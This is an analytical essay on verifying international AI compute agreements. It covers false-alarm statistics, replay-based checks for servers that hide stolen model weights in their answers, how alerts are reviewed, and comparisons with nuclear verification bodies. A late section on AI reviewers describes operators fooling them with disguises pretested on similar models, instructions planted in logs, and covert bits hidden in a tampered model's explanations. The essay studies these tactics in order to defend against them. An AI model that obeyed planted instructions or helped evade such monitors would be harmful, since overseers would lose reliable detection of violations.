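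The last two rows assume that some of the sensors' errors have a common cause. A power cut, for example, might reset the verifier's meter and interrupt the chips' own reports. If such events cause a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, adding the second sensor leaves about 11 false alerts, compared with one if the errors were independent. If they cause half, it leaves about 50, so the second sensor removes only about half of the false alarms.

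Shared causes also make alerts arrive together. If 500 of the clusters depend on the same regional grid, one fault could trip both sensors at all of them on the same night, after months with hardly an alert. A verifier with only enough reviewers for the average number of alerts would be overwhelmed.

It therefore helps to choose sensors that fail for different reasons. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies a current probe that the verifier owns, which would still give true readings if the operator falsified the chip's counters. But the counters and the probe both respond to the chip's power use, so a legitimate job whose power use rises and falls as it does in training might set off a false alarm on both. A network tap would be a better second check on that job, since it records network data instead of power.

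Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". Nobody can measure how independent they are until the layers have run side by side long enough to show how often they raise false alarms together.

### Checking again and again

The chance that at least one of *n* independent honest checks raises a false alarm is

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

This is the same formula that gives the chance of finding a bad chip in a random sample, so repeating checks increases false alarms as well as detections. If a verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on 63% of days. If the chance is one in a million, that falls to 1% of days, or about four days a year.

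The power meter makes 288 checks a day, one every five minutes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm a day if the checks were independent. The 5% rate in the chip-counting example was tolerable for a quarterly count, but with 10,000 checks a day it would produce an average of 500 false alarms daily.

The verifier can do better by judging the whole day at once. Kimpson and colleagues did this with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% for each day-long run. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but the day-long test caught at least 87% of such runs. If the stretches were independent, such a run would trigger about 78 of the 288 checks, compared with about three at an honest site, and the test would almost never miss it. The test missed up to 13% of these runs, which suggests that stretches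 from the same run tend to be caught or missed together.

Even the day-long test would produce about ten false alarms a day across 10,000 sites.

### What replay tests have measured

The most useful measurements come from work on checking inference by replay. A language model picks each token partly at random, but its choices become nearly repeatable if the operator records the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and checks whether the model would have picked each token given the text before it. Because every check uses the text of the finished answer, an innocent mismatch at one token doesn't affect the checks on later tokens.

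In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched on replay. They added up scores for the mismatches, set their threshold from honest runs, and reported how well the method detected various faults at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the honest runs came from two types of chip, the range of normal scores widened. For one of the two models in that test, this made a small change in the sampling settings harder to detect. A verifier that approves more kinds of hardware will avoid some false alarms but miss smaller deviations.

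Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.40–1.75% of tokens. Since an answer can have hundreds of tokens, between 41% and 87% of the answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm for every answer with a mismatch would be useless because it would flag so many honest answers.

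The obvious improvement is to ignore mismatches that rounding errors could easily explain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a system meant to catch a hacked server that hides stolen model weights in its answers. The system scores how plausible each token is, given the seed. In tests with one model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens still received the worst possible score, so the system also checks whether the token was among the model's most likely choices.

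The resulting false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives two figures. The rate is below 10^-2, or 1%, in the abstract, but 10^-2 per cent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token independently, about 95% of honest 300-token answers would be flagged at the higher rate and about 3% at the lower one.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine the scores of many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category. For each model, the rule raised a false alarm in 98–100% of honest streams of 250 answers. Even if only 1.6% of honest answers set off the alarm, about 98% of such streams will contain at least one false alarm.

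Their alternative keeps a running total of the evidence. It starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by a factor after each answer. The factor is above 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and below 1 if it doesn't. In an invented case, 20% of honest answers contain such a mismatch, and the factors are 1.8 and 0.8. On honest traffic, the average factor is

*0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1*

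so the total has no tendency to grow. If tampering raised the share of suspicious answers to 50%, the total would typically pass 200 after about 29 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their alarm to go off when the total reaches 200. By a theorem in probability, a total of this kind has at most a 1-in-200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200 on honest traffic. The team allowed another 0.5% for the possibility that they had underestimated the normal mismatch rate, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit covers the whole life of the monitor, so checking more often doesn't increase it.

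In the tests, none of the 1,000 honest streams for each model raised an alarm. The team made these streams by resampling a much smaller set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be. The guarantee also holds only while the users' questions, the model and the software resemble those used in the calibration. An operator that updated its software might need a new calibration, and honest customers who started asking different questions could cause false alarms. The method can also be slow, and 250 answers were not enough for it to detect some of the subtler simulated thefts.

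A monitor of this kind for each of 10,000 servers could still produce up to 100 false alarms in total. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all of them below 1%, the verifier would have to limit each server's chance of a false alarm to about one in a million, which would delay the detection of real tampering.

### Does a cheater need to be caught only once?

Cankaya argues that a verifier needs to catch a secret cheater only once, but in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* he also expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If each of a million daily checks had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the system would raise about one false alarm a day. The verifier would then have to recognise a single real detection among hundreds of false alarms a year.

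False alarms can also weaken deterrence by leading reviewers to dismiss real alerts. In the earlier example, a detection probability just above 10% was enough to deter a state. Suppose the sensor catches 90% of violations but, after months of false alarms, reviewers uphold only one real alert in ten. The chance of exposure is then 9%, which is too low to deter the state.

Reviewers may have good reason to become sceptical of alerts. In the example with 10,000 clusters and one sensor, someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time. Commenters on Cankaya's draft expected a cheater to exploit this weakness. Cankaya wants tests to identify the typical false positives and their causes before anyone relies on the system.

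One way to investigate fewer false alarms without a second sensor is to wait for repeated alerts from the same cluster. Real violations tend to recur at the same place, while random errors scatter. Suppose the verifier checks the 10,000 clusters once a week for ten weeks and opens a case only after a cluster's third alert. If the errors are random, the checks will produce about 1,000 false alerts, but only about one honest cluster will reach three. All five violators will almost certainly reach three, provided they keep cheating throughout.

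This doesn't help with a violation that lasts a single day. It also doesn't help with a compliant cluster whose workload is permanently unusual, because that cluster may trigger an alert every week. A reviewer has to find the cause once and adjust the cluster's threshold.

Another reply is that hiding among ordinary errors limits how much a cheater can do. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their checks would slow the theft of model weights at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By that time the model might be out of date, and the security team would have had months to notice other signs of the theft. The limit would offer little protection against someone who wanted to steal a short password or run a small influence campaign, because they would need far fewer answers.

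The verifier can also test its reviewers by adding known violations to their queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers dismiss most of the added violations, the verifier's real detection rate is much lower than the sensor's.

Cankaya's claim is fairly convincing for large training runs, which last for weeks and should leave traces in several places. It is much weaker for brief violations that depend on what a model was used for, because the verifier may get only one ambiguous alert.

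### Bank alerts and reviewers' hours

Banks already handle alerts on this scale. Their software screens payments for signs of money laundering, and staff decide which alerts to report to the authorities. In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further inquiries from law enforcement.

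The institute wanted lighter reporting rules, so it had an interest in showing that much of the work was wasted. An alert that didn't lead to a report was not necessarily a mistake, and the survey could not count the money laundering that banks missed. Still, the figures show that institutions can keep reviewing alerts when only a small share lead to a report, if the law requires it and they can afford the staff.

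The table estimates the staff that AI monitoring would need at various false-alarm rates, assuming that the rates from tests and simulations would hold in the field. It also assumes that a reviewer takes half an hour to dismiss a false alert and works 1,500 hours a year; both of these figures are invented.

| Monitoring system | False alerts a day | Reviewer hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
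| A million replays a day, one error in a million | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Day-long power test at 10,000 sites, 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented detector, 10,000 clusters daily, 1% | 100 | 50 | 12 |
| Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, 10,000 clusters daily, 3.06% | 306 | 153 | 37 |
| Five-minute power test at 10,000 sites, 1% | 28,800 | 14,400 | 3,500 |

The two power tests use the same kind of meter. Pooling the readings over a day cuts the number of reviewers needed from 3,500 to one, a much larger reduction than a verifier could achieve by training its staff to work faster.

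Half an hour covers only a first look. If one false alert in ten leads to a request for records and another ten hours of work, the average rises to an hour and a half, and the number of reviewers in the third row rises from 12 to about 37. Operators who had done nothing wrong would also have to answer about ten requests a day between them.

Site visits are even scarcer. MIRI's draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Even one false alert a day is 365 a year, so reviewers would have to resolve nearly all of them from records or by telephone.

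### Setting a threshold from the costs

A verifier should choose its threshold by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed violation. Suppose that in the 10,000-cluster example, raising the threshold cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. On average, this avoids 90 false alarms and misses one more violation. It is worthwhile only if a missed violation costs less than 90 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $20,000 in staff time and disruption, the break-even point is $1.8 million. An unlicensed rental of a few chips might do less harm than that, but a secret frontier training run would presumably do far more.

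Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include its effect on how reviewers respond to the next real alert. A lower threshold lets the sensor detect more violations, but if false alarms make reviewers less likely to believe the system, they can act on fewer violations overall.

Different users of the same detector may reasonably choose different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that wants to avoid flagging legitimate customers. But a provider that chooses its own threshold will probably set it too high for the public's good, because annoying customers hurts the provider, while a missed violation mostly harms other people.

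The verifier also needs a separate threshold for each thing it might do about an alert. An action is worth taking when

*chance of a violation > cost of the action ÷ harm it would prevent*

Suppose stopping a violation would prevent $10 million of harm. A site visit that costs $200,000 is then worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 2%. Shutting down 10,000 H100s for ten days would lose about $4.8 million in rent at $2 an hour, so the chance would have to be above 48%. In the invented example, the chance of a violation after an alert from one sensor is 4%, which justifies the visit but not the shutdown. If two independent sensors agree, the chance is 80%, which justifies either. If half of their false alarms have a shared cause, the chance is only 7%, and most of the shutdowns ordered by a verifier that assumed independence would hit honest operators.

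The harm from a missed violation is much harder to quantify when the violation is a rival state's secret AI programme. Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and perhaps agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the two sides could not agree on a number of on-site inspections. Both sides' numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections.

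## Who reviews the alerts

The threshold determines how many alerts arrive. Someone then has to work out what each one means, using records from several organisations, most of which have a stake in the conclusion.

### What a reviewer does

Suppose a 72-chip rack in Johor stops answering location checks one afternoon while the racks on either side keep replying. The reviewer first considers known causes. A technician may have switched the rack off, or its power supply may have failed. The verifier's list of known causes should include the evidence that confirms each one. For example, a power failure should appear in the site's power readings at the same minute. Without that requirement, reviewers could attribute almost any missing rack to maintenance.

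If no known fault explains the alert, the reviewer compares sources. The operator's repair log might list the rack as returned to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can confirm whether the rack arrived, the haulier can say whether it collected anything that day, and the loading-bay camera may show a crate leaving. The reviewer should gather these records before discussing them with the operator, because the operator could otherwise change its story to match.

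A second reviewer then reads the evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion. Suppose each would wrongly dismiss 20% of real violations. If a case closes only when both dismiss it, they will wrongly close 4%. This rule also creates extra work, because if each reviewer would keep 10% of false alerts open, the pair will keep 19% open. As with two sensors, the benefit shrinks if the two make the same mistakes. If half of each reviewer's wrong dismissals have a shared cause, such as a misleading manual or an impatient boss, the pair will wrongly close about 11% of real violations.

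Both reviewers record their reasons, including the explanations they ruled out and any new fact that would reopen the case. Closed cases have to stay searchable so that reviewers can compare them with later alerts. One rack sent for repair is ordinary, but if a fifth leaves the same hall within a year, always with the same haulier, reviewers should look again at the first four.

Finally, the reviewers close the case or pass it on. To pass it on, they need only a written account of why the innocent explanations failed, not proof of a violation.

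### Who could do the job

No single organisation has everything needed to resolve the case of the missing rack.

| Reviewer | Access | Skill and staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Sales, repairs and some data from the chips | Knows the hardware best and can afford to hire | Sells to the customers it checks |
| Cloud provider | Customers' names, bills and use of the machines | Runs such machines every day | Loses business if it accuses customers, and may be the suspect |
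| National agency | Export licences, customs records and intelligence | Knows the law; often short of engineers | Independent of the operator but not of its own government |
| International agency | Whatever its members agree to provide | Would have to recruit and train | Depends on many states for money and consent |
| Rival state | Its own intelligence, plus any access a treaty grants | Strong in a few large countries | Has a motive to find violations, and secrets |

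The vendor and the cloud provider are well placed to discard alerts caused by known faults because they already hold the records, but they are poorly suited to making the final decision. A reasonable compromise would let them close routine cases but require them to send the evidence for a random sample of those cases to someone who doesn't sell chips or computing.

Neighbouring states have reviewed each other before. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC. But the two countries had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, and the IAEA also inspects the plants.

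Even when a state's own analysts are right that a rival has broken an agreement, it may need a neutral party to persuade others. In 1983, American satellites revealed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. American analysts correctly judged it a violation, but the Soviet government did not admit this until 1989.

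### Who sees a problem in Nvidia's data

Some foreign cloud providers must now install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the tool looks for errors and for unusual power use or temperature, then shows any anomalies to the user. The first person to see a problem is therefore normally the customer. Newer chips also run authenticity checks, daily or on demand, and the customer is normally the first to see those results too.

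The customer also controls how alerts are handled. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page in the tool's user guide, explains how to send alerts to an email address or mute a type of event across the whole fleet. This control is sensible for warnings about disk space. The guide's example alerts include low memory and security problems, but not a chip in the wrong country.

Even the "compute zone", the label that groups machines by location, comes from the program on the customer's server. A rack that moved from Johor to Shenzhen could keep its Johor label. Nvidia's location estimates, which are based on network delays, would be better evidence if auditors can see them.

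A signed inventory report is a likely form of audit evidence, and Nvidia's *Reports* recommends it for that purpose. The customer generates and downloads the report, Nvidia's service signs it, and anyone can check the signature with free software. A valid signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since.

The signature doesn't prove that the report is complete. The customer can filter a report by site, group of machines, tag or period. An operator with 10,000 chips could leave out a missing rack of 72 and give BIS a genuine report on the other 9,928. An auditor would have to ask which filters the customer used, then compare the total with Nvidia's sales records. The signatures also don't go into a public log, so the auditor can't use one to check whether the customer generated a less flattering report and withheld it.

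Nvidia's instructions describe a problem worth including in a reviewer's list of known faults. If Nvidia replaces its signing key, an old report will fail a check against the new key. Nvidia therefore advises anyone whose check fails to ask the customer for a fresh copy before concluding that the report is forged.

It is still unclear whether BIS can search the service directly or only read what customers hand over, and whether Nvidia's staff must report an anomaly they notice first.

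### Can Nvidia judge its own customers?

Nvidia is looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer who will report to both its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, according to IANS. Reporting to the board is valuable because bad news about a large customer would otherwise go only to Huang, whose company profits from the sales.

Lawmakers have harshly criticised Nvidia's past controls. After the company's general counsel testified in private, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, told senators that until recently he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough, and that Nvidia was taking steps to prepare better.

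A vendor also has a legal reason not to look too closely at alerts. Several export-control requirements depend on what a company knows about the buyer and the intended use, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website. An alert that an employee has read and understood may count as such knowledge. US rules also treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, which weakens the incentive, but avoidance is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a signed review. Congress could help by requiring vendors to review alerts by a deadline and keep the results.

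Outsiders sometimes find things that a vendor's own checks miss or don't cover. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit networks, traced $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company. A reviewer would want to know both facts when deciding whether an old inventory was still correct, though neither shows that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

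### What government agencies can check

BIS has the legal authority that Nvidia lacks, but it is small for the job. In 2024, it had fewer than 600 employees to oversee controlled exports of every kind. Its officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be and are used for the purpose stated on the licence. BIS completed more than 1,500 of these checks in 2023, a record at the time. As recently as 2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Transformer reported that the agency's limited resources had made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling.

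One false alert a day that needed a visit would use up about a quarter of the 1,500 checks BIS made for all goods that year. Ten a day, as in the day-long power test at 10,000 sites, would require more than twice that many checks. The agency can therefore send officers only to the few cases that desk reviewers cannot explain.

Officers often choose to check buyers who already look suspicious, so they should fail more often than the average customer. BIS therefore could not use the share of checks with unfavourable results as a base rate for chip smuggling.

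BIS is also part of a government that may want the sales BIS polices. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer in 2025 that White House policy had shifted towards protecting US chip firms' market share. IANS reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November 2026 after hearing from senior government officials. A BIS official who doubted Nvidia's account of a customer would have known that those officials were likely to side with Nvidia.

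The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the same department as BIS. It evaluates AI models and relies on voluntary agreements with developers to see unreleased ones. It could say whether a model was unexpectedly capable, which might prompt questions about how much compute went into it, but it isn't responsible for finding missing hardware, such as a rack in Johor.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers, mainly over models. If the documents it requests from a developer are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and ask for access to the source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, with a written statement of the facts and reasons. This resembles the first half of a review procedure, but the office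 has no register of chips to consult.

### How the test-ban organisation handles an event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has the clearest division of labour. Its treaty has not entered into force, but the CTBTO already runs more than 300 monitoring stations. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

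Software in Vienna picks out signals and tries to group those that came from the same event. It produces three lists of events over several hours, adding data from more stations as they arrive. Analysts then review the last list. They correct the times and locations, delete false events that the software created by combining unrelated signals, and add events it missed.

In comparisons that computer scientists made around 2010, the analysts rejected roughly half of the events on the software's last list. The software had also missed about three in ten of the events on the analysts' final list. At those rates, analysts would delete about 50 events from a list of 100 and add about 20.

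The analysts make mistakes as well. The developers of NET-VISA, a newer program, found that it missed about 60% fewer events than the existing software and detected some that the analysts had missed. So when a monitoring agency measures how well its sensors work, it can't treat its reviewers' decisions as a perfect record of what happened.

After the review, the organisation can screen out events that look natural, such as those deeper than anyone could have drilled. The treaty leaves it to member states, rather than the organisation, to judge whether the remaining events were nuclear explosions. Member states can also get the underlying data.

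A small earthquake in North Korea on 23 September 2017, three weeks after the country's largest nuclear test, showed how this can work. China's earthquake agency first called it a suspected explosion, while South Korea's weather agency said it was natural. After further analysis, the Chinese agency agreed that it was natural. The two governments had different interests, but they had similar evidence and could check each other's reasoning.

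An AI agency could copy part of this arrangement by sending every member the same corrected list of unexplained events, such as a missing rack or a pattern in a site's power use that resembles training, without accusing anyone. Small states would get analysis they could not afford to do themselves. But the logs that explain a data-centre alert, unlike a recording of an earthquake, may contain many trade secrets. If members could not see those logs, they would have to trust the agency's analysts far more than they trust the CTBTO's.

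### How the IAEA evaluates a state

IAEA staff focus less on any single alert than on whether the evidence about a country's whole nuclear programme is consistent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, divides this evidence into what the state reports, what inspectors and instruments find, and everything else, including news reports and information from other states. Staff compare the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

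The agency's system for handling public information is an example of daily review. Software searches for nuclear keywords and adds new articles, photographs and social media posts twice a day. It labels each item by country and facility, and an AI model predicts how relevant the item is. An analyst then confirms or discards the item and corrects its labels. Each analyst covers particular countries, and so has the background to notice when a known company starts buying unusual equipment. According to Krawec, this work takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

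In the case of the missing rack, the operator's declaration would still list 10,000 chips, but an inspector might count 9,928. A local newspaper might report a theft from a lorry, or an online seller might advertise a rack of the same model. None of these would settle the case alone, but together they would let the reviewer decide whether to investigate theft, a clerical error or smuggling.

Krawec compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI and rates how feasible each equivalent is. Of the three examples she discusses in detail, a public database of AI news, papers, patents and chip shipments gets the highest rating, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies rank second. A complete hardware inventory for each data centre would be far more useful for checking compute, but it gets a low rating because no central body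 has the power to demand one.

That ranking is a little discouraging because the easiest evidence to collect is also the easiest for a secretive operator to keep free of incriminating signs. Krawec acknowledges that coverage would be incomplete and recommends checking public information against voluntary disclosures and independent measurements. She also points out that formal standards for verifying AI development don't exist yet. A reviewer can't say an operator has broken the rules until someone has written them down precisely.

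A yearly conclusion would be too slow for AI compute, because a large training run can take as little as a month. The IAEA itself checks some weapons-usable material monthly. An AI agency could use an annual evaluation to look for slow drift and inconsistencies, but it would need analysts working on urgent alerts every day.

### The agency in MIRI's draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that would combine features of both organisations. Its Information Consolidation division would receive intelligence from member states and reports from whistleblowers. Other divisions would track chips and check how declared sites use them.

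The analysts would advise an Executive Council of 15 states, which would make the decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the full membership would elect the other ten, but no state would have a veto. After reading the division's analysis, the council could ask for more information, propose a challenge inspection or drop the matter. An inspection would need a majority of the council, or eight votes if all the seats are filled.

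A state could also raise a concern directly with another. The other government would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this didn't resolve the concern, the first state could take the dispute to the council. These deadlines are a good idea because they let a reviewer record a failure to respond. But they may be too short for an honest operator that has to recover months of logs, and they don't establish what counts as a sufficient answer.

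The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of people approved in advance so that states couldn't use this step to stall. Inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the treaty. If the agency decided that a declared training run broke the rules, it would have to give all members enough information to judge for themselves, as the CTBTO does with earthquakes.

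The council is the weak point. The draft's voting rules do not require a member to step aside when the vote concerns its own data centre. The same governments would decide both whether to investigate and whether a violation had occurred. A state that depended on the suspect for trade might vote to drop a case that its own experts found convincing. Publishing the analysts' recommendation alongside the vote, with secrets removed, would at least show when this had happened.

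### Could AI do the first review?

Cankaya's design would use AI inspectors because no human staff could read millions of samples. The IAEA already uses AI to rank items for analysts. Proposals that let software close a case without a person seeing it would give AI a larger role.

AI review is attractive for its secrecy as well as its speed. A human inspector who reads a company's training logs will remember some of them. An AI reviewer could run on sealed computers at the operator's site, release only "close" or "pass on" for each alert, and have its memory wiped afterwards. A thousand verdicts could reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

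A reviewer is also supposed to give reasons, but a 200-word explanation takes roughly 1,200 characters, enough to hide nearly 10,000 bits if someone had tampered with the model. The AI could instead choose from a fixed list of 16 reasons, which would release only four bits. The full explanation could stay in the sealed room for inspectors from both sides to read if there was a dispute.

An AI reviewer could save a lot of staff time. The earlier example, with 10,000 clusters and one sensor, produced about 100 false alerts and 4.5 real ones. If an AI reviewer dismissed 95% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones, staff would receive about five false alerts and 4.3 real ones, so nearly half of their cases would be genuine.

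A Swedish breast screening trial of about 80,000 women offers some evidence that this kind of sorting can work. In one group, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. The group sorted by software needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found at least as many cancers in it. The trial is only a partial guide to monitoring data centres, because a person still read every scan and nobody was trying to fool the software.

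A cheating operator would try to fool an AI that reviews alerts. It could test disguises on a similar model until one worked, then use the same disguise every day. It could also put instructions in the logs, hoping the AI would follow them. Running three copies of the same model would not help much, because all three would probably make the same mistake. Models from different developers would be better, although a government might reasonably fear that a rival had trained its model to overlook certain things.

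Rereading a sample of the AI's dismissals is a weak safeguard, since so few would be real violations. At the rates above, people would have only about a 50% chance of finding a wrongly dismissed violation in a random sample of 300 closed cases. They would learn more by adding known violations to the queue, as with human reviewers. Someone would have to keep inventing new test cases, because an AI that recognises old ones may still miss violations that are hidden in new ways.

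For now, it would be safer to let AI close a case only when a simple program can confirm the explanation, such as a power cut that also appears in the utility's records. In other cases, the AI could gather the documents and suggest an order for people to read them.

### When reviewers explain an alarm away

Better tools do not remove a reviewer's reluctance to find problems. Plan A gives the United States and China strong incentives to keep their agreement, and its instruments are meant to reveal cheating, but people still have to interpret ambiguous readings. The plan's own failure scenarios include regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate risks because they want a project to succeed.

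One objection to the plan, which builds on those scenarios, is that officials may persuade themselves that an awkward alert came from a faulty meter, even if their government has no incentive to cheat. They might do this without being corrupt, for example because they have a summit the following week or because they approved the data centre themselves.

Political interests may have influenced the review of a satellite alert in 1979. On 22 September, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, the pattern that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. Earlier double flashes recorded by Vela satellites had turned out to be nuclear tests. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Many intelligence analysts and weapons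 scientists disagreed, and the dispute has never been fully settled. The panel may have been right, but the White House had a strong interest in its conclusion, because a confirmed test would have been very awkward for President Carter when the likely suspects included Israel.

Pressure can also push reviewers towards finding a violation. Before the Iraq war, American analysts had strong reasons to avoid missing a weapons programme, and they wrongly concluded that Iraq had one. A rule that just required reviewers to be more suspicious would have made that mistake worse.

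The critics of Plan A who raise this problem suggest a code of conduct in which leaders and reviewers promise to tell the truth, accept responsibility and repair the harm they cause. Asking for these promises does little harm, but an official who can explain away an alert can also explain away a breach of the code, and the promises are hardest to check when they matter most. Changes to the procedure look more useful.

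Two reviewers who report to the same minister do not provide much of a second opinion. One could instead work for the national agency and the other for an international one, with both required to agree before a serious case closes. This would expose more secrets and lengthen the queue, so it makes sense only for the few cases that remain open after the first review.

A monitoring agency should publish its reasons for closing cases, with technical details removed. The White House released a version of the Vela panel's report, which allowed other scientists to challenge its argument. If even an edited explanation would reveal too much, the agency could publish how many cases it closed for each reason. If it suddenly attributed half of them to "network fault", someone would ask why the network was failing so often.

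Dissent should be protected, and recording it in a file is not enough. The people who make the decision, and preferably a body that oversees them, should receive the dissent with the main finding. The classified American estimate on Iraq in October 2002 included the State Department intelligence bureau's objection to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The objection was right, but the public version of the estimate left out much of the disagreement.

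The dispute over Megaspeed shows why this matters for chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that the Commerce Department had reportedly muzzled investigators looking into the company, according to Hendrix. Her opening statement did not present evidence for this allegation. If it is true, more sensors would not have helped, because the department already had people asking the right questions. Those investigators would have needed a legal way to send their objections to Congress without losing their jobs.

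*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives whistleblowers unusually broad protection. It covers employees, officials, suppliers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers asylum. It is less clear about whether these protections cover an analyst inside the agency who thinks the council has wrongly closed a case, since the analyst may have no new violation to report, only a different reading of evidence that everyone has seen.

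If reviewers had an absolute right to keep a case open, a reviewer from one state could object to every closure to keep a rival state under suspicion. A written dissent could instead send the case to a new panel once, with a deadline, and reviewers whose objections regularly failed would lose some influence.

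## From an unexplained alert to a decision, and who may act

Even after reviewers have ruled out the usual explanations for a failed check, they may not know whether anyone cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and asks readers to suggest a procedure that both sides could accept, preferably one that draws on experience with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

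### What a failed check can mean

Suppose the sealed computers rerun a translation and get a different answer from the one the operator recorded. A stray particle may have flipped a bit, one of the machines may be faulty, the checking software may have a bug, or the operator may have used a forbidden model.

Repeating the check separates some of these causes. A flipped bit almost never recurs, so the second run passes. A faulty machine fails again, but a healthy one of a different design passes. A software bug causes failures on every machine, including on known honest jobs of the same type. If healthy machines pass the known honest jobs but still fail this one, the cause is what the operator ran or recorded.

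Telling those last two apart is much harder. An engineer who logged software version 4.1 when the chips were running 4.2 leaves the same mismatch as an operator who swapped in a forbidden model. The sealed computers can check for the engineer's mistake by repeating the job with version 4.2. They can't check a record that the operator says it has lost, and a cheater has reason to lose any record that would prove a breach.

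Cankaya's demand for a verdict of error or malice would often mean guessing when records are lost. It seems better to let the parties close a case as unexplained after a fixed time, with modest consequences such as more frequent checks at the site. This would give operators a reason to keep good records without the verifier having to accuse anyone of cheating.

### Seven steps with deadlines

No AI agreement has an escalation procedure yet, so the one below is an illustration. The deadlines for explanations and site access come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the four days for a vote come from the nuclear test-ban treaty. The other times are guesses.

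| Step | Time allowed | Who decides | Standard of proof | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical recheck | 1 day | The verifier's engineers | Any failed check | All the operator's data |
| Private explanation | 5 days | Two reviewers | The failure recurs on healthy machines | The existence of the case |
| Wider disclosure | 10 days | A standing panel of experts | The explanation fails a test, or nobody can test it | Trade secrets |
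| Site visit | 10 days, with 4 for a vote and 1 for access | The agency's council | Specific facts point to a breach | Anything unrelated to the suspected breach |
| Finding | 10 days | A panel that did not run the investigation | A breach is more likely than not | The evidence, though not the reasons |
| Consequence | At once | The council or a national authority | Higher for measures that are harder to reverse | Little |
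| Appeal | Request within 30 days | Judges with no earlier part in the case | New evidence or a serious procedural error | The same as for the finding |

The steps up to the finding could take 36 days, but 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The parties therefore need to decide what happens to a suspicious job in the meantime. Stopping the chips would punish honest operators before any finding. A milder measure would let the chips keep running but forbid the operator from moving the model off the site. An innocent operator might have to delay a launch but would not lose the run.

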